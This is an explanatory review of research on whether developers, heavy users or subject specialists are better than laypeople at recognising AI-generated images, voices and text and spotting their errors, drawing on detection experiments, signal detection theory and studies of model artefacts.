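# Whether Expertise in Building Generative Models Helps People Detect Their Outputs and Errors

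## What counts as expertise and how detection is measured

A generative model is a trained system that produces new images, text, sound or video resembling the data it learned from. Many people assume that those who build or study such systems are better than others at recognising their outputs and noticing errors in them. This assumption matters when an organisation chooses someone to check AI output. It could choose a developer, who knows how the model works, someone who uses such models all day, or a specialist in the subject, such as a radiologist for scans. All three could be considered experts, but they know very different things.

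Mistakes in this kind of checking already cause disruption. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to study professional checkers. The opposite mistake, dismissing a genuine photograph of a cracked bridge as a fake, could have been far worse.

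Three kinds of generative model come up repeatedly in this research.

- **A generative adversarial network (GAN)** consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One produces images and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. As the image-maker gets better at fooling its opponent, its pictures start to fool people too. StyleGAN, which produces portraits of people who do not exist, is the GAN that most face studies use.
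- **A diffusion model** learns to reverse a process of decay. Its developers add random noise to images step by step, and the model learns to take the noise away again. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion work this way.
- **A language model** learns from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by choosing a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Nothing in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so fluent text can contain errors.

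### Four kinds of expertise

Developer expertise is knowledge gained by designing, training or studying generative models. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) looked for its effect by comparing AI students, teachers and professionals with everybody else on a set of real and StyleGAN faces. User expertise comes from frequent use, without knowledge of how the models are built. A copywriter who has drafted with a chatbot every workday for two years may recognise phrases it often produces without knowing how it generates them. Domain expertise is professional knowledge of the output's subject, such as a radiologist's knowledge of chest X-rays or a lawyer's knowledge of contracts.

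Perceptual ability is a separate category, since nobody acquires it by studying AI or practising a profession. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, measured how well people distinguish similar-looking objects, including invented shapes new to every participant. This general skill predicted success at picking the real face from a pair better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. Its benefit may be limited to visual tasks, though. *Human Detection of AI-Generated Faces and Voices is Not Domain-General*, a preregistered study in which the same people judged faces and voices, reports 65% accuracy for faces and 54% for voices, and no evidence that skill at one was correlated with skill at the other.

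The four kinds of expertise often overlap in one person: an engineer who trains image models probably also uses them every week. Studies often don't separate them. Chow and colleagues, for example, measured AI experience by asking participants seven questions, including how often they used AI image tools, how confident they felt about spotting AI content, and how familiar they were with the underlying techniques. They averaged the answers into one index, which had practically no correlation with test scores (r = −0.026). This is decent evidence against a large effect of general familiarity with AI, but weaker evidence about developers, because only one of the seven questions covered technical knowledge and few people in an ordinary online sample have trained a model.

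### Recognising AI output and finding mistakes in it

Source detection means judging whether an item came from a generative model or from a person, camera or microphone. Error detection means judging whether an AI output is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because both involve examining AI output closely and finding something that seems wrong.

Recognizing that a model wrote a text (source detection) is a different task from finding the text's mistakes (error detection). Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary that lists a dose of a blood thinner ten times too high. A cardiologist might recognize from the smooth, padded phrasing that no colleague wrote it but overlook the dose, while a pharmacist might catch the dose but think a junior doctor wrote the summary. Knowing who or what wrote a summary doesn't establish whether it is correct, since language models write many accurate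 summaries and tired doctors write inaccurate ones.

Jobs also differ in which of these skills they require. A newspaper picture editor needs source detection. An overseer, a person responsible for checking AI output and able to reject or correct it, usually knows that a machine produced the document and needs to judge whether it is right. Most experiments on human judgement concern source detection, and researchers developed the tests below mainly for that purpose. The same calculations apply to errors if "AI-made" is replaced with "wrong" and "genuine" with "correct".

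### The usual test, and what accuracy leaves out

In a typical experiment, researchers show participants a set of items one at a time, half genuine and half AI-made, and ask them to classify each as one or the other. Kamali and colleagues followed this design with 32 US government analysts. They selected 50 real photographs and 50 AI-generated images with matching content, then gave each analyst an initial 40 images with no time limit. Before any training, the analysts classified 72% correctly, whereas guessing on a balanced set yields 50% on average.

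Participants in such a test know that they are looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a news feed. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, mostly of manipulated videos. When researchers asked directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from about 58% to 75%. When they asked a vaguer question, such as whether viewers had noticed anything, the share who mentioned a fake ranged from 0% to 83.5%. Other researchers used seven-point ratings of realism or measures borrowed from machine learning, so many of the results cannot be compared.

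Even in a well-run test, accuracy alone doesn't show how well a judge recognizes AI-made items and how well they recognize genuine ones. Two rates measure this separately. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that the judge calls AI-made, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the judge calls AI-made. According to a University of Birmingham handout on detection experiments, when a test has equal numbers of AI-made and genuine items, accuracy equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Very different pairs of rates can therefore produce the same accuracy.

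Signal detection theory splits a judge's performance into two numbers, sensitivity and criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) provides the formulas. The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of artificiality, and that the judge answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a threshold. The strength of the impression follows one bell curve for AI-made items and another for genuine ones. AI-made items tend to give a stronger impression, but the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

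d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The judge leans towards answering "AI" when c is negative and "genuine" when it is positive.

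Two invented judges, Anna and Ben, each see 100 AI-made and 100 genuine images. Anna catches 90 of the fakes but also calls 50 of the genuine images fake. Ben catches only 50 fakes but calls just 10 genuine images fake. Each gives 140 right answers out of 200, so both have an accuracy of 70%. For Anna, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0, which gives d' = 1.28 and c = −0.64. For Ben, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is again 1.28 while c is +0.64. They are equally good at telling fakes from genuine images, but at work Anna would tend to flag genuine images and Ben would tend to miss fakes. Bias also lowers their accuracy, since an unbiased judge with the same d' would get about 74% right.

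Real data can be more lopsided than this. In one experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants correctly identified real photographs 62% of the time and faces generated by ChatGPT only 20% of the time. Those figures give a d' of roughly −0.5 and a c of nearly +0.6. Participants leaned strongly towards "real", and did so even more for the fakes than for the photographs, which the overall accuracy of 41% doesn't show.

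Separating d' from c can also correct researchers' readings of their own results. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared an online listening game with a 2021 version of the same game. Accuracy on fake voices fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more sceptical but are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis. Their published rates imply that c moved from 0 to about −0.10, which supports the claim that listeners are more sceptical, but also that d' fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, which means listeners now separate real from fake less well. The recordings changed between the two rounds, with 138 voice systems instead of 13, so these figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the listeners.

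Some researchers, including Chow and colleagues, avoid bias toward answering "real" or "fake" by showing two items at once and asking which is genuine. Suspecting everything doesn't help in this format, because exactly one of the two is real. People also score higher on pairs, because a pair supplies more information. In standard signal detection theory, a person with a d' of 1 and no bias scores about 69% on single items and 76% on pairs, so those two scores from different studies may reflect the same skill.

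### How well laypeople do

To say that experts have an advantage one needs to know how well laypeople do, that is, participants with none of the expertise under test. The figure that other papers quote most readily comes from Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, who pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. By medium, the averages were:

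| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |

Diel and colleagues describe this as performance at chance level, but their intervals show only that the pooled data do not rule out chance. The data do not rule out 60% either, and the audio row is compatible with almost any accuracy. A second measure in the same analysis, an odds ratio of 0.64, corresponds to a 39% chance of detecting a fake, which is clearly below chance. The two results may be consistent if people tend to answer "genuine", but a pooled average cannot show whether they do. A later meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covered 36 studies of still face images with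 13,197 participants and arrived at 56.1%. That is almost the same number, yet Stockner, Convertino and colleagues conclude that people do perform above chance, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the precision of the estimate. Both figures are best used as rough averages for untrained people judging fakes that were good for their time. Diel and colleagues included only studies with high-quality fakes, so their average is a poor guide to how well people detect the typical AI images they see online.

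Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, updated the evidence with 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. In seventeen, the researchers expressed no confidence that people can beat chance, in six they expressed confidence that people can, and in the other seven they took no clear side. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. The summary that people mostly perform near chance needs more caution than the Diel figure does. Seven of the studies had eight raters or fewer, and Ramos based the confidence intervals on the number of raters, ignoring how many judgements each one made, so a small study will almost always look inconclusive. By this method, two raters of university application statements who were right 97% and 99% of the time do not count as better than chance. The tally of researchers' conclusions also has problems. It includes a study of cloned voices with 294 listeners among the seventeen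 pessimistic ones, although Ramos's own confidence interval for that study lies above 50%.

About half of the studies in the Ramos review tested surgeons, lecturers, clinicians or other people with a professional connection to the material, so the review is a poor baseline for laypeople. Ramos also searched only Scopus and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, stopping after 100 in a row yielded nothing. The review is most useful as an overview of recent work and for its finding that results differ by medium, with voices easier to judge than images and images easier than text.

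Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz has the opposite strengths. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed one week of play in August 2024. About 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right, which the researchers call slightly better than flipping a coin. The researchers mixed easy and hard pictures from several generators, rather than selecting pictures for their power to deceive, hoping to show people something like the average output of the time.

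A coin flip is an awkward comparison here because the set was unbalanced. Some 194,000 of the images shown were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, more than the players did overall. The published counts allow a fairer estimate. Players identified 63% of the AI images and mislabelled about 40% of the real ones as AI, which gives a d' of a little under 0.6 and almost no bias toward either answer. They could therefore tell the difference slightly. The totals do not quite add up, since 17,340 complete games of 15 images make 260,100 judgements, not 287,000, but a discrepancy of that size would hardly change the conclusion. The researchers collected no personal data, so nobody knows how many players worked with image generators, which is a more serious problem for the present question. The images also came from systems that were current in 2024, and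 Roca and colleagues expected newer ones to be harder to spot.

These averages conceal wide differences between individuals. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that of 15,205 people who judged at least ten images, 34% got at least nine of their first ten right. Random guessing would achieve that about 1% of the time. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier, in Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), objects to the popular claim that people cannot tell the difference: "what you have is a distribution of people". The spread matters more than the mean to anyone choosing an overseer, and whether a job title or qualification helps identify the people who detect best remains an open question.

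### Why comparisons of experts and laypeople go wrong

Testing whether expertise helps requires a fair comparison, and most of the available ones share a few faults. Many rely only on participants' own reports of their expertise. Hulzebosch and colleagues at least offered concrete options, from "heard of it" to AI study and AI-related work. They asked the question after showing the images, to avoid influencing the answers, but by then nearly half of the participants had received feedback on every image and knew how well they were doing. Müller and Choong asked listeners to rate their IT skill from 1 to 5, but a listener who chose 5 may run an office network and never have used a speech model. People's general assessments of their own ability are also a poor guide. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), most people believe they can spot AI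 faces, and in Chow and colleagues' study, participants' confidence had no visible relation to their scores.

Self-selection is harder to see from the results. Hulzebosch and colleagues recruited through Facebook, Reddit, WhatsApp and similar channels, and Müller and Choong's listeners chose to visit a public website. AI researchers who click on a link to a game about spotting fakes may well enjoy looking for them, and so may be better at it than their profession as a whole. Dropouts narrowed the Hulzebosch sample further, since 95 of the 591 people who began the survey left before the end and the researchers excluded their answers.

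Groups with and without AI experience also tend to differ in age and schooling. University samples make this worse; the 200 participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024), for example, came mostly from universities and were 25.7 years old on average. Somoray and colleagues found that older people did worse in one study but no differently in several others, and that education and profession had no effect. Age differences may therefore matter little, but readers can't tell unless a study matches its groups or adjusts for the differences. Hulzebosch and colleagues compared their two groups with a plain t-test, which does neither. They also marked "I don't know" as wrong, so a group more willing to guess would score higher without being better at detection.

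Researchers also choose which items to show, and they seldom use a model's unfiltered output. Hulzebosch and colleagues picked 1,000 StyleGAN faces by hand, discarding those with obvious faults, and also removed a few real photographs that looked odd. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, a team at Northwestern University kept the 450 most photorealistic of 3,000 images. Müller and Choong's game used the most deceptive voice systems more often as it progressed. The choice of items can have a large effect on scores. The 165 participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) scored 54% on 120 deliberately difficult pictures, compared with 62% in the Microsoft quiz.

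Experts and laypeople in a single study see the same items, so this kind of selection does not by itself create a false gap between them, but it can change the size of a real one. Removing the glaring faults leaves only subtle cues, which might favour people who know where to look. If the selection also removes the subtle cues, everyone performs near chance and no expertise can show. Chow and colleagues chose an older GAN for this reason, judging that performance on newer faces would be too close to chance to reveal differences between people.

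## How knowledge of a model could turn into skill at spotting its output

People who build generative models might recognise the outputs because they know which artefacts (visible, audible or verbal traces) a particular design tends to leave. They have also looked at thousands of outputs whose origin they knew, and they know what the models usually get wrong. This knowledge helps people identify a model's output only under certain conditions, and those who have never trained a model can pick up much of it.

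### What building a model teaches

A developer who understands a model's design may know what to look for. For example, if a model makes pictures by repeatedly enlarging a coarse grid, the pictures may contain faint repeating patterns. Knowing this helps a viewer only if the pattern remains in the finished picture, is large enough to see and comes from a design the viewer knows. An engineer who has spent years on GANs may know little about the traces that diffusion models leave, and pictures on social media are rarely labeled with the generator that made them.

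Developers also see many outputs whose source they know. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* describes patterns that a Northwestern University team noticed in each generator's output while making the study's pictures. Midjourney's pictures often kept a stylised look that was hard to remove, people in Firefly's pictures seemed too cheerful, and Stable Diffusion often distorted bodies in group scenes. The team learned these patterns mainly by prompting the generators and looking at the results, so a heavy user could learn them too.

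A developer who sees only AI-made images may learn that generated portraits tend to have glossy skin without learning how often retouched magazine portraits have it too. The developer's hit rate and false alarm rate could then rise together because the criterion has shifted, with no improvement in d'.

People who know a model's typical failures know where to look. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a guide on the Which Face Is Real? website that Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West launched in February 2019, explains that StyleGAN's training concentrated on faces, so the backgrounds often went wrong. It also recommends checking for mismatched earrings, lopsided glasses and a third front tooth. Such advice works best on unselected output. In the Northwestern experiment, the team's hand-picked pictures looked more real to participants than 84% of unselected pictures from the same prompts. Anyone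 who wants to deceive can generate a dozen pictures and post the best one, which removes many of the typical failures.

### How StyleGAN's droplets appeared and disappeared

The first version of StyleGAN often left shiny blobs on its portraits, frequently where the hair met the background. The creators of the website Which Face Is Real? called these blobs a dead giveaway. They had learned many of their tips from a 2018 tutorial by Kyle McDonald, an artist who works with code, and they expected later models not to have the problem. By the end of 2019, Karras, Laine and colleagues had found the cause and removed it (*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, 2019).

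A generator of this type stores its unfinished picture as a stack of number grids called feature maps, each recording where some pattern is present. StyleGAN rescaled every map separately so that its numbers had a fixed average and spread. This normalisation made a picture's style easier to control but erased the maps' relative strengths. Karras and colleagues suggest that the generator learned during training to get around this by placing one enormous value in a small spot, which then dominated the rescaling.

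In an invented example, a map of 64 by 64 cells contains equal numbers of +1s and −1s. Its spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 1, so rescaling to a spread of 1 changes nothing. Replacing one value with a spike of 100 raises the spread to about 1.85. Rescaling then divides every cell by that figure, so the ordinary values shrink to about ±0.54. The generator could make the values in the rest of the map larger or smaller by changing the size of the spike. In the finished picture, the spike appeared as a droplet.

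Two findings support this explanation. The droplets vanished when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted, as one would expect if the generator depended on the spike. The group's replacement model, StyleGAN2, adjusts the network's weights according to the expected size of the signal. It no longer measures each map's actual contents, so a spike in one place has no effect elsewhere.

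The developers could look inside the network, where the droplet was present in every map from a resolution of 64 by 64 upwards, even when nobody could see it in the final picture. Someone who receives only the picture can't inspect those maps. But people outside the laboratory had already found the droplets by looking at portraits, without knowing anything about normalisation. The developers had to understand the cause to remove the flaw, but there is little sign that anyone needed to understand it to spot the droplets.

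StyleGAN2 had a flaw known as texture sticking. When a generated head moved, fine details such as hair and fur stayed at fixed positions on the screen instead of moving with the surface. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced this to aliasing, a distortion that arises when a grid is too coarse for the detail it carries. Each time the network enlarged its feature maps, faint traces of the old grid remained, and the trained network amplified them and used them as reference points for placing texture. StyleGAN3 removed these traces with much stronger filters. The flaw was clearest in motion, so knowing about it would have helped little in judging a single still portrait.

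Developers' knowledge can therefore go out of date because of their own work, since they fix the flaws they notice. Some of the flaws an experienced developer remembers no longer appear in the newest model. Remembering known flaws is still somewhat useful, because people can go on using old models and developers leave some flaws alone that are hard to fix. It becomes harmful when someone treats the absence of an old flaw as proof that a picture is genuine. The creators of Which Face Is Real? made a similar mistake when they advised people to ask an online match for a second photograph, because StyleGAN could not produce the same invented person twice. They expected the test to work for a year or two, but a team at Samsung's AI Center overcame the limitation within three months.

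### Words that come and go

Text shows the same turnover. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2021–2022 trend forward to 2024 and compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many. During the COVID pandemic, nearly all the words used more than expected were subject terms such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all style words, 379 in total, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Using such words in combination, Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model.

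The method analyzes a whole body of literature and cannot identify individual abstracts, as its developers point out. But its results suggest how useful a single word could be to a reader. A ratio of 28 for "delves" means that about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing the word would not have contained it had the earlier trend continued. In 2024 the word was therefore strong evidence that a language model had been used, unless many human authors had started using it themselves. Because the word is rare, a reader who relied on it would have had few false alarms but a very low hit rate.

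Common words tell a reader much less about any one text, though they are useful for estimating totals. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found "these" in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, where the earlier trend predicted 33%. They used this formula, in which q is the observed share and p the expected one:

share of texts a language model touched ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

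For "these" that gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. The extra abstracts must come from the 67% that would otherwise have lacked the word, so even if models added it to every such abstract they edited, they must have edited at least a quarter of all abstracts. With many marker words combined, the estimate for full papers reached 89% by the end of 2025. This estimate counts a paper if a model edited any part of it, and it assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its linear trend from 2018 to 2022, which becomes less certain every year. Holzwarth and colleagues consider direct editing by models a much larger influence than changes in how people write.

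The best-known marker words have become somewhat less useful for spotting model output. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that use of these words peaked around 2024 and then declined in 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) attributes the fall of "delve" to authors who noticed reports about such words in March and April 2024 and quickly changed their abstracts, since a change of model would have taken longer to show. Use of "significant", a far more ordinary word, kept rising.

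Models have changed as well. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", and they tended to use "via" and "beyond" when asked for titles. In the titles of real papers, those two words first rose clearly above their earlier trend in 2025. Both explanations are probably right, for different words and periods. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) adds that, since language models arrived, it has become much more common for style words to rise and then fall in computer science abstracts, possibly in part because people are trying to evade detection.

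Developers sometimes deliberately remove a verbal habit, as they did the droplets. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to raise) that had favoured creature metaphors in a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Users can suppress habits too. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT now follows an instruction to avoid em dashes, which many readers had taken as a sign of AI writing.

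### Signals that people cannot see

Much of what specialists know about detection concerns measurements that nobody can make by eye. Software can break a picture down into patterns that repeat at different frequencies, from broad gradients to alternations between neighbouring pixels. Images from GANs often have an unusual mix of these frequencies, which software can detect even when the picture looks flawless. Blurring and resizing can weaken this evidence, and detectors that learned the frequency patterns of GANs tend to fail on images from diffusion models.

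For text, the corresponding measurement is the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). Text written by a model tends to consist of tokens to which that model assigns high probability, so software can average the log-probabilities across a passage and look for suspiciously high values. The calculation requires access to the model. For closed models, as Kosch and colleagues note, researchers have to substitute a different one, which weakens the signal. A developer can't do this calculation mentally while reading a 400-word cover letter.

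StyleGAN2's redesign removed the droplet-shaped flaws that people had used to recognise fakes, but it also made the pictures easier for software to trace to the network. Karras and colleagues searched for an input that would make the network reproduce a given picture. The match was almost perfect for pictures from StyleGAN2, while the reproductions of real photographs differed visibly from the originals. A developer with such a tool may be excellent at detecting fakes, but that is little evidence of how well the same developer could detect them by eye.

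Expert knowledge has limits even when researchers write it into software. Early detectors used rules based on colour and facial anatomy. Hulzebosch and colleagues explain that these rules worked reasonably well on suitable images but were less useful in realistic conditions, such as when something covered part of a face.

### Why a better score need not mean a better-looking face

Developers also spend much of their time improving automatic scores, which respond to different things from human viewers. The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, a developer passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the two sets:

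FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the averages for real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ₉ are the covariances, which describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets are statistically more alike.

Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, compared FID with the judgement of 20 people. They saved a face generator at 24 stages of its training, with FIDs from 4.68 to 20.84, and took 30 faces from each stage. Participants saw these 720 faces and 720 photographs for about a third of a second each and answered "real" or "fake". Overall, faces from stages with a lower FID looked more real. The exceptions often involved glasses, skin or the area around the eyes. Badly drawn glasses made a face look fake even when it came from a stage with a low FID, while a face from a stage with a higher FID could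 be convincing if its glasses were well drawn.

Some of this mismatch was inevitable because FID describes a set of images. All 30 faces from one stage shared the same value, and some were bound to look better than others. The explanation involving glasses and skin also comes from inspecting selected examples from one generator. The StyleGAN2 results provide separate support, though. Replacing the normalisation step removed a blemish from most portraits but changed the FID only from 4.40 to 4.39. Karras and colleagues suspect that the recognition networks behind such scores respond mostly to texture, while people focus more on shape.

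A developer could therefore spend a year lowering FID and get little practice at noticing what makes a face look wrong. Other developers study the images themselves, as the StyleGAN team evidently did. The job title "AI developer" covers both groups. Nierula and colleagues also warn that long exposure to generated images can turn ordinary raters into experts.

### Which flaws require technical knowledge

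The Northwestern team sorted the visible flaws of diffusion images into five categories, and *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) is a practical guide based on them. For the experiment, the team marked the flaws in 218 of the images that participants had judged correctly less than 80% of the time. It also used a language model to sort the participants' written reasons for suspecting an image. The last column below is an inference from the examples.

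| Category | Examples | Share of marked images | Share of comments | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, merged bodies | 51.4% | 61% | Ordinary familiarity with bodies |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, cinematic lighting | 39.0% | 30% | Familiarity with generated and retouched images |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap merging into a jacket | 58.7% | 21% | Familiarity with the object |
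| Physical | Shadows in conflicting directions, wrong reflections | 9.2% | 15% | Some understanding of light and lenses |
| Sociocultural | Wrong uniforms, improbable behaviour | 5.5% | 4% | Knowledge of the place, period or people |

None of the five strictly requires knowing how a diffusion model works. A guitarist may notice slack strings that an AI researcher overlooks, and a Ukrainian soldier is more likely than either to notice a wrong uniform. Technical knowledge might help people decide which parts of a picture to check, but they could learn much of that from a one-page list. Knowing about cameras can also prevent false alarms, since a fish-eye lens bends straight lines in genuine photographs.

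Functional flaws seem to offer the best opportunity for people with subject knowledge. They were the most common category in the marked images, yet commenters mentioned them much less often than anatomical ones. The comments also covered easier images, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Viewing time gives better evidence. When participants had unlimited time instead of one second, their accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on images with functional flaws and by 11 on images with anatomical or stylistic ones. Average accuracy was nearly the same for all three, at 64% to 65%, so functional flaws were about as hard to detect overall. However, detecting them took a longer look and, in the team's view, familiarity with the objects shown.

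### When experience produces reliable intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for certain cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a long opportunity to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman was known for showing how experts go wrong and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. Confidence is not enough to justify trusting an intuition, because people can feel sure of a judgement in an environment where they have learned nothing. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals may have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others, without noticing which parts are which.

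Developers get excellent feedback on the model they are building because they know the origin of every sample. However, the cues that identify its output stay consistent only until the next redesign, and developers get no comparable feedback on pictures they see online, because no one tells them whether a picture they suspected was a genuine photograph.

Someone who uses a chatbot all day repeatedly sees the current model's habits, which stay fairly consistent between updates. But the feedback is one-sided, because the user knows that the chatbot's answers are AI-made and rarely learns whether a colleague's email was. Editors or teachers who compare drafts with authors' admissions of AI use, or with work written under supervision, would have a better chance to learn the difference.

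Radiologists study human anatomy, which is much more stable than the output of generative models. They learn whether their diagnoses were right from biopsies, operations and later scans, though often late, and they never hear about some of the tumours they missed. These conditions can help them become good at judging whether a scan shows disease. But they get almost no practice at telling real scans from generated ones, because generated scans seldom appear in ordinary practice and nobody labels them afterwards.

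If this reasoning is right, developers working without tools should have a modest advantage on unselected output from models they know, and little or none on carefully chosen output from unfamiliar models. If they clearly outperformed heavy users on output from unfamiliar models, knowledge of how models work would matter more than the StyleGAN case suggests.

Heavy users should do best on text from the models they currently use and lose some of that advantage when the style changes. They may wrongly accuse people who write like a chatbot unless they also get feedback on human writing. Specialists such as radiologists should recognise AI-made items mainly when the content breaks a rule of their field. They should have a larger advantage in detecting errors, particularly errors like those they already correct in colleagues' work. Perceptual ability doesn't depend on knowing a particular artefact,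 so it should lose less of its usefulness for spotting AI images when the generator changes than a memorised list of flaws would.

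## Tests of AI specialists on images, voices and conversation

People with a background in AI have outscored others in several tests of source detection, but usually by only a few percentage points. The exception is an online survey from May 2019, in which Hulzebosch and colleagues showed each participant nine real photographs and nine faces generated by StyleGAN. The 259 AI students, teachers and professionals classified 77.4% of the images correctly, compared with 61.7% for the 218 participants with less AI experience.

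### The gap on StyleGAN faces

The AI group did better on both kinds of image, so greater suspicion cannot explain its lead. The last two columns below are derived from the published accuracies.

| AI experience | Real photographs correct | AI faces correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 82.2% | 72.6% | 1.5 | +0.16 |
| Little | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.6 | +0.12 |

Both groups leaned slightly towards answering "real", by nearly the same amount. They differed in sensitivity by 0.9 in d', which is large.

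The values are approximate because "I don't know" counted as wrong. If the less experienced participants had chosen that answer for one image in five and the AI group never had, both groups would have been right about 77% of the time on the images they judged. A difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would still inflate the gap in accuracy. Hulzebosch and colleagues do not report how often each group chose "I don't know".

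The AI group's lead was about equally large in easy and hard conditions. On full-size images, with feedback after every answer, the AI group scored 86.0% and the others 73.1%. On images only 256 pixels wide, without feedback, the scores were 66.9% and 49.0%. In both cases the difference in d' is between 0.9 and 1.0. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, and accuracy on fakes across the whole sample fell from 76.5% at the largest size to 54.0% at the smallest. The steady lead is therefore a little surprising if specialists rely on tiny traces in the pixels. The AI group may have used larger cues, such as strange backgrounds, or the others may have answered "I don't know" more often when the images were small.

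Feedback does not explain the gap, because about 47% of the AI group and 46% of the others received it. Age might explain some of it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 on real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 among computer users. Computer users scored 3.65 points higher overall.

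These slopes allow a rough check on the 2019 result. It is rough because Kim and Kim used newer generators and tested people six years later. If the AI group had been ten years younger than the others, and had all used computers while the others all used phones, age and device together would account for roughly 6 to 10 of the 15.7 points. Even these generous assumptions do not explain the whole difference.

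Earlier practice with the same kind of face is a more plausible explanation. The website Which Face Is Real?, where visitors try to tell a real photograph from a StyleGAN portrait shown beside it, had opened three months before the survey. AI students were probably more likely than other people to have tried it, or to have seen StyleGAN's sample images in a lecture. Even a little practice improves detection. Participants saw only 18 images, but those who learned the right answer after each one caught 70.9% of the fakes, compared with 60.4% for those who did not.

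An experiment by Liu and colleagues, cited by Hulzebosch and colleagues, provides some evidence against this explanation. Participants saw many labelled examples before being tested on StyleGAN faces, yet their average accuracy was 63.9%, well below the AI group's score. However, the two experiments used different selections of images, so one may have been harder.

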